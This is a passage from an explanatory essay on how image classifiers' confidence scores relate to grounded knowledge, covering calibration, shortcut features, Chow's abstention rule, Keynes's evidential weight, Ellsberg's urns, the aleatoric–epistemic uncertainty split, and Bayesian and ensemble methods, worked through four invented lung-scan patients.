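# Telling a confident guess from grounded knowledge in pattern recognition

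## What a classifier's confidence says, and what knowledge would add

Pattern recognition is the branch of computing that sorts inputs such as photographs, recordings or medical scans into classes. A program that does this is called a classifier. It learns from labelled examples, such as chest scans that doctors have marked as diseased or healthy, and then assigns classes to unlabelled inputs. Most modern classifiers also give each answer a score, a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer is right. People commonly read a score of 0.98 as "98% confident".

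Engineers have good methods for checking whether answers with a score of 0.98 are right 98 times in 100. It is much harder to identify the grounds for a particular score, meaning the evidence behind it and the features of the input that produced it. A score of 0.98 may rest on hundreds of confirmed cases, on an accident of how someone took the picture, or on nothing at all. Philosophers have long argued about a closely related difference, between knowledge and a belief that merely happens to be true, and some of their examples fit classifiers fairly well.

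### From an image to a score

A scan enters the classifier as a grid of pixel brightnesses. Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which pass these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple function to them, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The later layers produce features, which are numbers that are large when the image contains some pattern, such as an edge, a texture or a patch of clouded tissue. Training, rather than a person, determines these features by setting the weights. The network can therefore respond to anything in the image that helps predict the label.

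The last layer combines the features into one number per class, the logit. Logits can have any size and either sign, so a further step has to turn them into probabilities. The standard choice is the softmax function. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it, with z₁, z₂ and so on for the logits:

score of class k = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

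Suppose a scan gets a logit of 2.9 for "diseased" and −1.0 for "healthy". Since exp(2.9) is about 18.17 and exp(−1.0) is about 0.37, the score for "diseased" is 18.17 / (18.17 + 0.37), or 0.98. Logits of 12.9 and 9.0 would give the same score, because only the gap between them matters. The two scores add up to 1 for any input, and there is no output for "neither" or "no idea", so even a photograph of a bicycle would have its score split between "diseased" and "healthy".

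Training starts from random weights. For each labelled scan, the training program computes the scores and then the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class. If the patient is diseased, the loss is 0.02 when the network gives "diseased" a score of 0.98, 0.51 when it gives 0.60, and 3.91 when it gives 0.02 and puts the other 0.98 on "healthy". The program works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and goes through the training set many times. The only data it uses are the images and their labels. Two networks that give the same scores to the same scans therefore have the same loss, even if one responds to the lung and the other to a mark in the corner.

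### Scores that match frequencies

The loss used to train such a network gives a good reason to treat its outputs as probabilities. If 60% of a group of patients with identical-looking scans have the disease, giving each patient a score of q produces an average loss of −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.984 at q = 0.9, and its minimum is 0.673, at q = 0.6. A loss is called a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when forecasters report the probabilities they believe. Some sensible-looking losses are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between the score and the outcome (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy), the average would be 0.6 − 0.2q, and a forecaster who believed 60% would do best to report 100%. Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, which is proper. For cross-entropy, Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that the expected loss is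 lowest if and only if the model's probabilities are the true ones.

That is a statement about expectations, but a real network learns from a finite set of scans, so engineers check its calibration, the agreement between scores and frequencies. For every p, an answer with a score of p should have probability p of being correct, so about 80 out of 100 answers with a score of 0.8 should be right. To check this, engineers run the network on labelled examples held back from training, sort the answers into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the fraction of correct answers there. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

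Guo and colleagues ran this check in 2017 and found that the networks of the day were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one, but its average score was well above its accuracy, while the old network's scores nearly matched its accuracy. Their explanation was that a large network soon gets almost every training example right, and after that, raising the scores can still lower the loss.

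The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number fitted on held-out examples. With a temperature of 2, the gap of 3.9 in the example above shrinks to 1.95 and the score drops from 0.98 to 0.88. This was enough for most of their datasets. With two classes, though, the new score depends only on the old one, so two patients who shared a score before the correction still share one after it.

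A classifier's calibration also depends on the population it is applied to. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) tested later image models on artificially corrupted photographs. Calibration error rose for every model on these photographs, even after temperature scaling had removed the general over- or underconfidence.

### A calibrated score with nothing behind it

Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients have the disease. A program that ignores the scan and prints 0.30 for everyone is then perfectly calibrated.

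This oddity arises because a calibrated score is an average, as *Beyond calibration* (2022) explains. It averages the true probabilities of all the inputs that get that score, where an input's true probability is the rate of disease among patients with exactly that scan. Suppose 1,000 patients all score 0.98. For 960 of them, the scan leaves no doubt, and all 960 are diseased. The other 40 have scans of a kind where the disease is present half the time, so 20 of them are diseased. In total, 980 of the 1,000 are diseased, as calibration requires, but no patient's true probability is 0.98. It is 1 for the 960 and 0.5 for the other 40. *Beyond calibration* gives an example in which the scores differ from the true probabilities for every input, even though the classifier is calibrated and as accurate as any classifier could be.

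A proper scoring rule does measure the problem. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) splits the calibration loss, which is one part of the Brier score, into the loss from scores that do not match frequencies and the grouping loss, which comes from giving one score to cases with different true probabilities. The 1,000 patients have an average Brier score of 0.0196. Their scores match the frequencies, so the calibration loss of 0.0096 is all grouping loss. The remaining 0.0100 comes from the forty coin tosses, and even a perfect forecaster would incur it. A classifier that told the forty apart from the rest would get a better Brier score, so training does push classifiers to separate them. But the problem is hard to notice, because a table of scores and outcomes shows 980 out of 1,000, which matches the scores. To find the forty, somebody has to look inside the group for patients whose rate differs.

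A scan unlike any other barely affects the training loss or the calibration check, because both are averages over a population in which such scans hardly occur. The network still computes a score for it, and that score may well be high. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks almost always produce high scores for inputs very far from their training examples.

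A ReLU network can be confident far from its training data because of the geometry of its outputs. The network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and inside each region every logit is an affine function of the input, the higher-dimensional version of a straight line. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses the fact that once an input is scaled up far enough, a single affine function describes the network from then on. Beyond that point, the gap between two logits typically grows in proportion to the distance. If it grows by 0.5 with each step, the confidence score passes 0.98 by the eighth step and 0.9999 by the twentieth, even with no training examples along the way.

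Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so image inputs cannot grow without limit. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that scores arbitrarily close to 1 are therefore not guaranteed for images. But with two classes, a gap of only 3.9 between the logits is enough for a score of 0.98.

Better calibration would not necessarily remove confident mistakes. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to every classifier before searching for such mistakes, so that those it found could be treated as systematic and not as a by-product of poor calibration.

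### True opinion and knowledge

Plato's *Meno* contains an early version of the problem. Socrates compares a man who knows the road to Larissa with one who has never travelled it but has the right opinion about which road it is. Either man can lead others there, so Socrates concludes that true opinion is as good a guide to action as knowledge. Meno wonders why anyone should then prize knowledge more. Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor, which ran away unless their owner tied them down. True opinions do all the good one could ask while they last, but they are easily lost until one "makes them fast with causal reasoning", in the Perseus Digital Library's translation.

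Much the same is true of scans. In a single patient's case, a correct answer is worth as much without grounds as with them. The grounds matter later, when the hospital buys a new scanner or a colleague disagrees and asks why.

Attempts to turn this contrast into a definition are more recent than is often assumed. In *Justified True Belief*, Verhaegh (2025) found that English-language textbooks rarely tried to define knowledge before the Second World War, and traced the attempt to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. A. J. Ayer came close to the now familiar definition in 1947. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) states it in full: a person knows that something is so if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

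The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Verhaegh retells two cases by the American philosopher Norman Malcolm in which friends are deciding whether to walk in a gorge that may have dried up. In the first, a walker believes there will be water for no particular reason. In the second, the walker believes it because it rained three days ago and the stream usually runs for at least that long after rain. In both cases they go and find water. Malcolm held that we should say the walker knew only in the second case.

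Philosophers disagree about what counts as justification. Internalists look for it in the believer's own evidence and experience. Process reliabilists call a belief justified if the process that formed it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. Reliabilism seems easier to apply to a neural network, and calibration may appear to settle whether the network's beliefs are justified, since a process that is right 98 times in 100 would count as reliable.

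But the success rate depends on how we describe the process. "This classifier's answers at 0.98" has a success rate of 98%. The same event is also an instance of "this classifier's answers on scans unlike its training data", which describes it equally well and may have any success rate. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, report Buijsman's proposal that the output has to be reliable only within a local range of circumstances, defined by a measure of similarity to the actual input. If that is right, a good record over the whole test set does little to justify an answer about a scan unlike any in that set.

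A justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time, but he used the case only to show that some true beliefs are not knowledge. A fuller version on the Cambridge University Press blog challenges the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. You glance at a wall clock and believe that it is 9:12. It is 9:12, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. You have relied on clocks all your life with good results, and your evidence is as good as people usually have about the time, so your belief is justified by ordinary standards. It still seems wrong to say that you know the time, because the position of the hands does not depend on the current time.

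Edmund Gettier published two cases in 1963 that show the same thing, and few epistemologists now think the three conditions are enough for knowledge. They have proposed many repairs, such as the safety condition, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false, but none is generally accepted. For judging classifiers, a complete definition of knowledge matters less than the two ways a belief can fall short of it. The believer may have no reason for the belief, like the walker, or a reason unconnected to the fact, like the person in front of the clock.

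### Four patients

Four invented patients carry these distinctions over to a classifier for a lung disease.

- Patient A scores 0.98 and has the disease. The scan resembles hundreds of confirmed cases in the training data, and the model responds to lung tissue.
- Patient B scores 0.98 and has the disease. The scan resembles nothing in the training data.
- Patient C scores 0.98 and has the disease. The scan resembles hundreds of confirmed cases, but the model responds to how the image is framed.
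- Patient D scores 0.60. The scan resembles thousands of training cases, and 60% of those patients had the disease.

The answer for B is like the belief of the walker who had no reason, and the answer for C is like the stopped-clock case. Framing can correlate with disease in the training data, perhaps because one ward takes its pictures differently and also receives the sickest people. A feature that correlates with the right label but has nothing to do with what the label means is called a shortcut. Shortcuts are also a practical problem. Grote and colleagues mention models that classify disease from annotations in the margins of medical images.

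D is in the list to show that doubt and ignorance are different. Its score is low, but it has more evidence behind it than any of the other scores. The uncertainty about D is aleatoric, meaning that it would remain even if one knew the true probabilities, while the uncertainty about B is epistemic, because the true probability itself is in doubt.

The answers for A, B and C are all correct, but the doctor who oversees the system should still distinguish between the cases, partly because the sensible next step differs. For A, the doctor should start treatment. Senge, Bösner and colleagues observe in *Reliable Classification* that doctors who know their uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the disease may consult the literature or ask a colleague before deciding, and that is the right response to B. For C, the doctor should have someone crop the image and run it again, and then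 worry about the results for every other patient from the same ward. For D, another thousand scans of the same type would leave the 60% about where it is, but a different kind of test might help.

The other reason concerns future patients. Grote and colleagues explain that statistical guarantees of accuracy cover only cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the hospital adopts a new standard for framing its scans. Answers like C's can then all go wrong in the same week, at the same high scores, while answers like A's stay as good as they were. This risk doesn't show up in a record of past outcomes, because C is counted there as a success.

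### When to abstain

Guo and colleagues write that control should pass to human doctors when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. C. K. Chow published the standard rule for deciding how low it must be in a 1957 paper on character recognition, and returned to the rule in 1970. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still cites both papers.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the modern form of the set-up. A correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and abstaining, which here means handing the case to a doctor, has a loss of c. If the top class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. The rule is therefore to abstain when 1 − p is at least c, or equivalently when p ≤ 1 − c, and otherwise to name the top class. If a wrong diagnosis is five times as bad as taking up a doctor's time, c is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8.

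In practice, the score is used in place of p. At a threshold of 0.8, the system answers for A, B and C, at an expected cost of 0.02 each, and refers D to the doctor, because answering would have an expected cost of 0.40. If an error is a hundred times as bad as a referral, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the doctor gets all four. No value of c separates A from B or C, because the rule uses only the score and their scores are equal. The rule also ignores how far a score is from the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that when c is 0.2, it makes no difference to the decision whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. At any threshold from 0.60 up to just below 0.98, the doctor sees only D, whose score is the best supported of the four.

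Chow's mathematics is correct. If 0.98 were the true probability for each of the three, and answering and abstaining were the only options, it would be correct to treat them alike, for the reason Socrates gave about the road to Larissa. But the proof needs the true probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they cannot be known exactly in practice.

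*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that, with cross-entropy as the loss, the optimal decision to abstain depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones, a measure of how far apart the two are. The threshold for abstaining varies from input to input. For patient A, hundreds of confirmed cases give some reason to think the divergence is small. For patient B, there is nothing to estimate it from, and the score would be 0.98 whether the divergence was small or large.

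## How much evidence stands behind a probability

Patient B's score of 0.98 is based on no evidence, and patient D's 0.60 is based on thousands of cases. The scores don't show this difference, so we need a second quantity to describe it. The economist John Maynard Keynes proposed one in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and called it the weight of an argument. The probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while the weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always increases the weight.

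Keynes wrote that, metaphorically, weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference. "Diseased" and "healthy" therefore have equal weight for any one patient, even when their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. Keynes did not think we could always compare weights. If one doctor has seen a patient's scan and another has seen the scan and a blood test, the second doctor's opinion has more weight. If one has seen only the scan and the other only the blood test, it may be impossible to say whose opinion has more weight.

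### Two urns

Keynes illustrates this with two urns. One contains equal numbers of black and white balls. The other contains them in an unknown proportion, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 in both cases, but the argument for 1/2 has more weight in the first.

Forty years later, Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used almost the same pair of urns to test how people choose. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in a ratio you don't know. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most of the people he asked did not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they preferred to draw from Urn II whether they were betting on red or black.

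No probability fits these choices. Let r be someone's probability of drawing red from Urn I. Preferring Urn II for the bet on red means that r is below 0.5, but preferring it for the bet on black means that 1 − r is below 0.5, so r is above 0.5. Ellsberg concluded that such people do not act on probabilities for Urn I. Their choices violate the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a rational person always bets as if they had assigned probabilities. They also contradict the economist Frank Knight, who thought that a person who did not know the ratio would have to bet as if the chances were equal.

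The bets were hypothetical, and the people who answered included well-known decision theorists. Some of them followed the axioms. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him, broke them and stood by their choices after thinking it over. After seeing a small sample from Urn I, such as one red ball and one black, people would pay somewhat more to draw from it, but still much less than for Urn II.

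Ellsberg uses the term "ambiguity" for what puts people off Urn I. It depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information, and on how far different pieces of it agree. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when there is plenty of data, if the data's relevance is doubtful.

### A distribution over probabilities

Machine learning researchers usually describe the difference between the urns with a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. Among all patients whose scans look like D's, some fraction p has the disease, and nobody knows p exactly. A second-order distribution assigns a plausibility to each possible value of p.

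With two classes, the Beta distribution is a convenient choice. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), so Beta(1, 1) is flat and all values of p are equally plausible. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the density by p for each diseased patient, which adds 1 to a, and by 1 − p for each healthy patient, which adds 1 to b. The probability that the next patient has the disease is the mean of the distribution, a / (a + b).

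Beta(1, 1) and Beta(500, 500) both have a mean of 0.5. The first describes someone who has seen no cases, and the second describes the same person after seeing 499 diseased patients and 499 healthy ones. If the next patient is diseased, the probability of disease rises to about 0.667 under the first distribution but only to about 0.5005 under the second. The sum of the two parameters, a + b, behaves much like Keynes's weight because it grows with every case, whatever the diagnosis.

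Weight is different from the narrowness of the distribution, and Keynes warned against a version of equating the two. Suppose someone starts from Beta(1, 1) and sees eight diseased patients in a row. The result is Beta(9, 1), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.090. If the ninth patient is healthy, the distribution becomes Beta(9, 2), with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.111, so it is wider even though there is more evidence. Width usually shrinks as cases accumulate, which makes it a decent practical guide to weight.

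Keynes also rejected the idea that weight is the probability that a probability is correct. If today's evidence supports 1/2, then 1/2 is the right probability on that evidence, even if tomorrow's evidence supports 2/3. This objection doesn't apply to second-order distributions as long as p stands for a rate in the world, such as the share of patients with a certain kind of scan who have the disease, because it makes sense to be unsure about a rate.

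A learner that reports only the mean probability loses the information about how much evidence supports it. Senge and colleagues use the example of a coin. Averaging over the possible values for the probability of heads gives 1/2 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin we know nothing about.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Engineers often want separate numbers for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the method based on Shannon entropy as arguably the most common. With two classes, the entropy of a probability p is

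H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, 1 bit, at p = 0.5. The method computes three quantities from a second-order distribution:

- The total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean.
- The aleatoric part is the average of H(p) over the distribution.
- The epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

If p were known, the only uncertainty left would be chance, measured by H(p). Since p is unknown, the method averages H(p) over the possible values of p. Subtracting this average from the total uncertainty about the outcome gives the mutual information between p and the outcome, which is how much learning p would reduce uncertainty about the next patient, on average.

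For Beta(1, 1), the mean is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The aleatoric part is the average of H(p) over a flat distribution, which is 1 / (2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits. That leaves 0.28 bits for the epistemic part. For Beta(500, 500), the mean and total are the same, but p is almost certainly between 0.45 and 0.55, where H(p) is close to 1. The aleatoric part is therefore 0.9993 bits and the epistemic part 0.0007.

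An ordinary classifier outputs a single probability, without a distribution over the values that probability might take. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that this in effect treats the probability as precisely known, so the classifier's epistemic uncertainty counts as zero.

On this measure, the bare scores of A and B therefore each have 0.14 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. To obtain a second-order distribution, engineers need something more, such as a Bayesian network or an ensemble.

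The result for Beta(1, 1) is also strange, because the method attributes 72% of the uncertainty to chance even though a person who has seen no cases is about as ignorant of p as anyone can be. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that a good measure would give the flat distribution the highest epistemic uncertainty. Under the entropy method, the highest value, 1 bit, goes to a belief split evenly between p = 0 and p = 1. A person would hold this belief if they knew that a coin had either two heads or two tails, without knowing which. They would already know a good deal about the coin, and a single toss would tell them the rest. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

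They object to the aleatoric part as well. Someone who knows nothing about p can infer only that the true H(p) lies between 0 and 1. The figure of 0.72 comes from averaging H(p) as if all values of p were equally common.

The same problem appeared in trained networks. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on increasing shares of two standard image collections, from 1% of the images to all of them. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the data, which does not depend on how many images a network has seen. But in three of the four set-ups, the estimate of it started high and fell as the training set grew, so the estimate included some uncertainty that came from a lack of training data.

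### The case for a single number

One might reply that none of this matters to a doctor who has to decide now. The argument goes as follows.

1. The cost of an action depends only on the action and on whether the patient has the disease.
2. If the rate p were known, the expected cost of an action would be p times its cost for a diseased patient plus (1 − p) times its cost for a healthy one.
3. When p is unknown, the doctor should average this expected cost over the second-order distribution.
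4. The expression in premise 2 is a straight line in p, and the average of a straight line is its value at the mean.
5. The doctor should choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

Two beliefs with the same mean therefore lead to the same action, with the same expected loss. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(500, 500) are interchangeable, and so are the two urns.

The argument is valid. People who insist on Urn II have to reject the averaging in premise 3 or the rule in premise 5, and decision theorists have long disputed whether they are right to. Keynes found it hard to think of a clear example in which weight should affect a decision. But the argument covers only a single choice among fixed actions. Doctors can often find out more before they choose, and the value of finding out more depends on the whole distribution.

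Suppose a wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 1 in either direction and a right one carries no loss. Both beliefs have a mean of 0.5, so deciding now has an expected loss of 0.5 under either. Now suppose the doctor first looks up the confirmed diagnosis of one earlier patient with the same kind of scan. Under Beta(1, 1), the probability of disease moves to 2/3 or 1/3. The doctor chooses the likelier diagnosis and is wrong one time in three, so the expected loss falls to 0.333 and looking up the case is worth 0.167. Under Beta(500, 500), the expected loss falls only to 0.4995, so looking up the case is worth 0.0005.

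If looking up a case costs 0.05, the first doctor should do it and the second should not. Even an unlimited supply of such cases would be worth only about 0.013 to the second doctor, compared with 0.25 to the first. The same reasoning can reverse the preference for Urn II over Urn I. Someone who can draw many times, replacing the ball and choosing a colour anew each time, can learn which colour is more common in Urn I. If all ratios were equally likely at the start, they would eventually win about three bets in four, compared with one in two from Urn II.

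Keynes asked how far one should go in collecting evidence before acting. He saw no principle that would settle this "very confusing problem". The calculation above supplies one, which is to keep collecting evidence as long as the expected saving exceeds the cost of collecting it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) builds a general account of uncertainty on the same idea. It measures uncertainty by the expected loss of the best available action, and the reducible part by how far new data would lower that loss. The result depends on the chosen loss. For the doctor with the flat belief, half of the expected loss is reducible, whereas the entropy method gave 28%.

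### Two words for many concepts

Bickford Smith and colleagues think that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have caused confusion because researchers use the two words for many more than two concepts. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the noise in the training data, the noise in the evaluation data, the entropy that would remain after unlimited further data, or the average entropy that the method above computes. This average is only an estimate of the entropy that would remain, and it can be far off. Under the flat belief, the estimate is 0.72 bits, but unlimited data would leave 0.14 bits if the true rate is 0.98 and a full bit if it is 0.5. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that, for the experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, it would have been more accurate to assume that further data would remove all the uncertainty.

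The epistemic term is still useful for choosing which examples to label. Engineers who can label only a few more examples often choose those with the highest mutual information, and this tends to work better than choosing by total entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that the term better predicts what a model will learn from the next example than what it would learn in the long run.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven published views of the two terms and show that some contradict each other. Their example is again the belief split between p = 0 and p = 1. This belief has the maximum epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement between hypotheses, but almost none if it means the number of hypotheses not yet ruled out. A third school defines epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data, which can't be determined from the belief alone.

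Researchers also disagree about what counts as "aleatoric". Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some error will remain however much data they collect. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others call it epistemic because fitting a curve would remove it.

Patient D raises the same difficulty, even without a modelling error. A blood test might divide the thousands of patients with scans like D's into a group in which nearly everyone has the disease and a group in which hardly anyone does. Whether the uncertainty about D is reducible or irreducible then depends on whether somebody can order the blood test or has only scans. Kirchhof and colleagues cite two engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that modellers use the labels only to tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

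Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the two terms with quantities that refer to a stated decision, a loss and a way of collecting data. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms as a rough guide to a method's purpose, as long as authors say what they mean each time. The second proposal seems enough for the four patients. If p is the rate of disease among patients with a given kind of scan, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about p, and B and D clearly differ.

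### Patients B and D

Suppose patient A's scan resembles 500 earlier cases, 490 of them diseased, and D's resembles 5,000, of which 3,000 were diseased. B's scan resembles no earlier cases. One way to represent the belief about B is to keep the score of 0.98 but give it the weight of a single case, which gives Beta(0.98, 0.02).

| Patient | Belief | Mean | Mean after one more healthy case | Aleatoric part (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
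|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(490, 10) | 0.98 | 0.978 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| B | Beta(0.98, 0.02) | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.046 | 0.095 |
| D | Beta(3000, 2000) | 0.60 | 0.5999 | 0.971 | 0.0001 |

A single healthy patient with a scan like B's would halve B's probability, while A's and D's would hardly move. The scores did not show this difference. D has by far the most total uncertainty, but almost none of it is epistemic.

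B's epistemic part is still surprisingly small, at about a third of the 0.28 bits for Beta(1, 1). The two parts must add up to the entropy of the mean, which is 0.14 bits at a mean of 0.98. The epistemic part therefore cannot exceed 0.14 bits while the mean stays at 0.98, however little anyone knows about scans like B's. The value of information has a similar limit. If a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1 and the doctor accepts the 0.98, the expected loss from deciding now is 0.02, so further research could not reduce it by more than 0.02.

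Putting a wide distribution around B's score therefore doesn't justify consulting a colleague unless the mean also changes. Since no evidence supports the 0.98, a doctor could reasonably set it aside and start from something like Beta(1, 1). One confirmed case would then be worth 0.167. For D, more scans of the same kind would be worth almost nothing, but a test that perfectly separated diseased from healthy patients would save 0.40.

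Counting cases does not distinguish patient C from patient A if C's scan also resembles 500 earlier cases, 490 of them diseased. C then gets the same Beta(490, 10) as A, with the same mean and the same two kinds of uncertainty. Keynes counted only relevant evidence towards weight, and Ellsberg recognized that data can be plentiful but of doubtful relevance. The counts do not show whether those 500 cases are relevant to C, because that depends on what the network responded to in them.

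## Bayesian networks and ensembles: ignorance as disagreement between models

The beliefs about patients A, B and D in the last table came from counting similar cases. A neural network keeps no such counts, so engineers usually get a second-order distribution from many networks that have different weights but fit the same training scans about equally well. On a scan like A's, all these networks give nearly the same score, because a network that scored it very differently would also have got hundreds of training cases wrong. On a scan like B's, their scores can differ widely. The spread of the scores serves as a measure of ignorance.

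### A probability for every network

Ordinary training ends with a single setting of the weights. Bayesian learning gives a probability to every possible setting, in four steps.

1. The engineer chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any data come in. A common choice gives each weight a bell curve centred on zero, so that small weights are more probable than large ones.
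2. For each setting of the weights, we multiply together the scores that the network would give to the correct labels of the training scans. The product is the likelihood.
3. We multiply the prior by the likelihood and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1. This is the posterior.
4. The score for a new scan is the average of all the networks' scores, weighted by the posterior.

In symbols, with w for the weights:

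P(w | data) ∝ P(w) × P(data | w)

score(scan) = average of score_w(scan) over P(w | data)

The cross-entropy loss, summed over the training set, is the negative log-likelihood. Ordinary training therefore looks for the single parameter setting with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian neural network uses all the settings, weighted by their posterior probability.

Suppose there are only two candidate networks, equally probable at the start. On each of ten training scans, the first gives the correct label a score of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.8. The likelihoods are 0.349 and 0.107, so the posterior probabilities are 0.76 and 0.24. After a hundred such scans, the first network is more than 100,000 times as probable as the second.

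Now suppose that both networks give 0.9 to the correct label of every training scan, but the first scores patient B's scan at 0.98 and the second at 0.02. Their likelihoods are equal however many scans there are, so each network keeps its probability of 0.5 and the averaged score for B is 0.50. If the engineer had started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the first network, B's score would be 0.97. The training data don't favour either network, so B's score depends entirely on the prior.

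### Cheaper substitutes for the posterior

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest. It draws sample networks from the posterior by following a long simulated path through the space of weights, but it is very slow for large networks. The common methods collect a set of plausible networks with less computation.

Dropout sampling needs only one trained network. During training, the program switches off a random share of the units at every step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Engineers normally use all the units after training. In dropout sampling, they instead run the same scan through the network many times, with different units switched off at random each time, and treat the outputs as if they came from different networks.

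The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It places a bell curve around the trained weights, narrow in directions where a small change would worsen the fit to the training data and wide where it would hardly matter. Many versions do this only for the last layer. For example, a network might predict a number from two features, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 1. If all 500 training examples activate only the first feature, at strength 1, the variance of the first weight shrinks to 1/501, or about 0.002, while the second weight keeps its prior variance of 1. A new input that activates only the second feature therefore has about 500 times the epistemic variance of one that activates only the first at the same strength.

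A deep ensemble is simpler still. Engineers train the same kind of network several times on the same data, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and compare the networks' predictions. In a variant called bagging, each network trains on its own random sample of the training set.

The Laplace method can miss an unfamiliar scan if the earlier layers turn it into the same features as a familiar one. The last layer then receives the same input for both scans, so the variance stays at 0.002. Distance-aware networks try to fix this. One of them, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), limits how far each layer can stretch distances. Together with connections that carry each layer's input forward, this limit helps keep the network from giving distant inputs the same features. SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian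 process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar outputs. With the usual settings, its uncertainty is small near the training examples and rises to the prior level far from them.

### Five networks and three patients

Suppose the clinic retrains its network four more times, giving it an ensemble of five. The first score in each row below is from the original network. The last two columns are calculated with the entropy method from the previous section, using the five networks as the second-order distribution.

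| Patient | Scores of the five networks | Average | Aleatoric part (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.140 | 0.0015 |
| B | 0.98, 0.12, 0.91, 0.35, 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.574 | 0.384 |
| D | 0.60, 0.58, 0.61, 0.59, 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.970 | 0.0006 |

The original score of 0.98 for B was an accident of the starting weights. The five networks' average for B is 0.62, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 now refers B to the doctor. B and D have almost the same average, but the epistemic part of B's uncertainty is hundreds of times as large as D's. Patient C would probably get five scores like A's, since all five networks learned from pictures with the same framing.

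The example works because the five networks disagree about B. But they have the same architecture, training data and training method, so they could also have agreed on a wrong answer.

### What the spread leaves out

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that this is a general problem. They distinguish five reasons why a trained model can differ from the truth:

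- Approximation error: even the best model of the chosen type does not fit the truth, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve.
- Estimation bias: training on limited data pulls models away from the best one in a systematic direction. Engineers deliberately hold networks back, for example by penalising large weights or stopping early, so that they do not memorise the training set, and this makes the learned function too smooth.
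- Data uncertainty: a different sample of patients would have produced a different model.
- Procedural uncertainty: different starting weights or a different order of examples would have produced a different model.
- Distributional uncertainty: the new cases come from a different population than the training cases.

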